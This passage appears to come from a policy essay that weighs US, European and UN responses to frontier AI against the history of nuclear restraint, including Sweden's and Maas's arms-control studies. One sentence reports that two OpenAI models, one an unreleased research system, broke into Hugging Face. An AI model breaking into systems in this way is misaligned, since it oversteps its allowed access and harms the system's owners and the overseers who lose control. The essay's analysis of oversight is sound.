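Erlander delayed because he feared dividing his own party, a pressure American Republicans do not yet face. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump led the opposition to the September proposals and dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance urged caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House.

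A few Republicans disagree. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after the breach, Trump's ally Steve Bannon was on the programme of an AI conference with Sanders, and one Republican representative is backing the SAFE AI Act. These politicians have voters to appeal to, since 54 per cent of Republicans say AI is moving too fast. They might become a faction, but in late 2026 they could not make the president change course.

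Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump can veto the bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A Democratic majority therefore lacks the power over Trump that Inga Thorsson's federation had over Erlander, whose party needed the federation's support to stay united.

The Trump administration opposes a slowdown, but it restricted some frontier models for security reasons in June, before the employees' letter and the September polls. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These steps suggest that frightening capabilities influence this administration more than public opinion does.

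### Delays of weeks

Companies have delayed some work voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its pause in July. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic also pushed back the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, and that some employees of the two companies want to stop training new models altogether.

Delay worked in Sweden partly because it made the bomb more expensive to approve later. A short pause in AI has no such effect, because the company keeps its chips and staff while chips and training methods improve elsewhere. The next model may be cheaper to train after the pause than before. A delay could still help if governments used the time to write rules and train inspectors, as the signatories argue, but no American law yet limits frontier training.

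### Pride, rivalry and regulation

Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Hymans expects a leader who wants the bomb to combine fear of a rival with confidence that his or her own nation should lead. To apply his theory properly, a researcher would have to score Trump's speeches. A realist would reply that China is a capable competitor whatever an American president thinks of his own country.

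About eight in ten American adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Competition with China therefore looks more like a reason leaders give for opposing restraint than something most voters demand. That could change quickly if a Chinese company took a clear lead.

National pride may slow the AI race as well as speed it up. The Chinese government put self-reliance ahead of speed when it discouraged purchases of American chips, although industrial policy explains that choice at least as well as national identity does.

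Identities based on regulation have so far produced rules for AI rather than renunciation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets safety obligations for the most capable models but allows companies to train them, and the European Commission wants to build large computing centres where European companies can train their own. A German or French politician can be proud of European regulation and still want a European frontier model, partly to avoid depending on American ones.

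Neutrality could also support either policy. Swiss supporters of the bomb argued that a neutral country had to be able to defend itself alone, and the same reasoning would favour a Swiss AI model that neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off. An opponent could reply that a neutral country should host inspectors and negotiations. In their nuclear debate, the Swiss took years to move from the first view to the second.

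Governments may find diplomacy a more attractive role than abstention. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed it. Swedish politicians who gave up the bomb found a similar role in disarmament talks. But Sweden's diplomats eventually helped to negotiate a treaty that forbade their own country to build a specific weapon, whereas a government can accept the principle of human control without cancelling anything.

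### Rules on use and rules on development

Governments are closer to agreeing on how armies may use AI than on who may develop it. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. They would still have to adopt the rules, which is harder than agreeing to write them.

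A norm on how AI is used is easier to accept than a norm against frontier development, which would require countries to give up the technology itself and the profits from it. A country can promise not to let machines decide whom to kill and still sell AI to hospitals and banks.

Nuclear history is less encouraging for this view. By 1968 governments had agreed on a binding treaty against acquiring nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers have never accepted a general treaty against using them. One reason is that inspectors can measure nuclear material. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a Soviet missile banned by a 1987 treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in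 an AI system before it happens.

Rules on how AI is used are particularly hard to monitor. A drone that waits for a soldier's approval may need only a software update to attack without it. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, is digital and can advance in small laboratories, which would make development hard to monitor too. Frontier development is easier to monitor because training requires very large computing campuses. A rule against very large training runs may therefore be easier to check than a rule about weapons, though it may be harder to agree on.

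Norms on how AI is used already have some support inside the companies. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure, while both were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. In Rublee's account of social conformity, states face penalties for breaking a norm, but in this case the government penalised a company that kept to one.

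A norm on use would also miss some of the danger, because an AI model can act while its developers are still testing it. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research system that the company never intended to release. A nuclear weapon in storage, by contrast, does no damage unless there is an accident.

### Maas on expert communities and unbuilt technologies

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2019) drew three lessons for military AI from the control of nuclear weapons. He argued that building norms into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised groups of experts can start arms control. Third, he argued that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex systems produce even when nobody does anything unusual, so promises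 of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

The second lesson fits the employees' letter best. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, meaning experts who share an understanding of a problem and advise governments that rely on them. The signatories know the technology better than most officials, and they agree on the danger even though they work for rival companies. But their employers sell the technology, which gives a sceptical government an easy reason to discount their advice. Independent experts would be more convincing, though fewer of them can see what happens inside the companies.

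The accident argument raises a concern about the Geneva talks. Governments could agree on a rule that a human must approve each attack, but an operator with only a few seconds to decide may approve whatever the machine suggests. The rule would then be popular and widely accepted without making the weapons much safer.

Maas's later survey, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), covers technologies that governments and companies could have pursued but did not. Its examples include radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet, and Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton bomb. It also includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas argues that people forget technologies that nobody built, so they underestimate how often restraint happens.

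Many of these cases are poor evidence of the kind of restraint at issue here. Maas accepts that some projects ended because officials thought they would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something else. Conflicts of interest among the state elite ended others, such as France's hovertrains. The United States could drop nuclear-powered aircraft without much sacrifice because it had ordinary bombers and missiles. A government that gave up frontier AI would have no such substitute unless it could rent someone else's model.

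Delays are also hard to count as restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it, so no one had decided against it. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to build "machines that think", but other researchers continued and eventually produced today's AI. Estimating how common restraint is also requires a count of the dangerous technologies that people considered and built, not just a list of unbuilt ones.

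In a few of the cases Maas surveyed, states seem to have held back out of real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure, which suggests that factors other than technical failure can stop a technology. He lists three features that helped states hold back on their own: a long and uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thought all three were absent or weaker for AI.

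The first two still count against restraint. AI companies earn money from each new model, and several of them compete to build the next. The 2026 polls and the anger about data centres suggest that public aversion to AI has become much stronger in the United States. However, much of it concerns jobs and electricity bills. Campaigners would have to turn it against frontier training, as Thorsson turned a general fear of nuclear war against a Swedish bomb.
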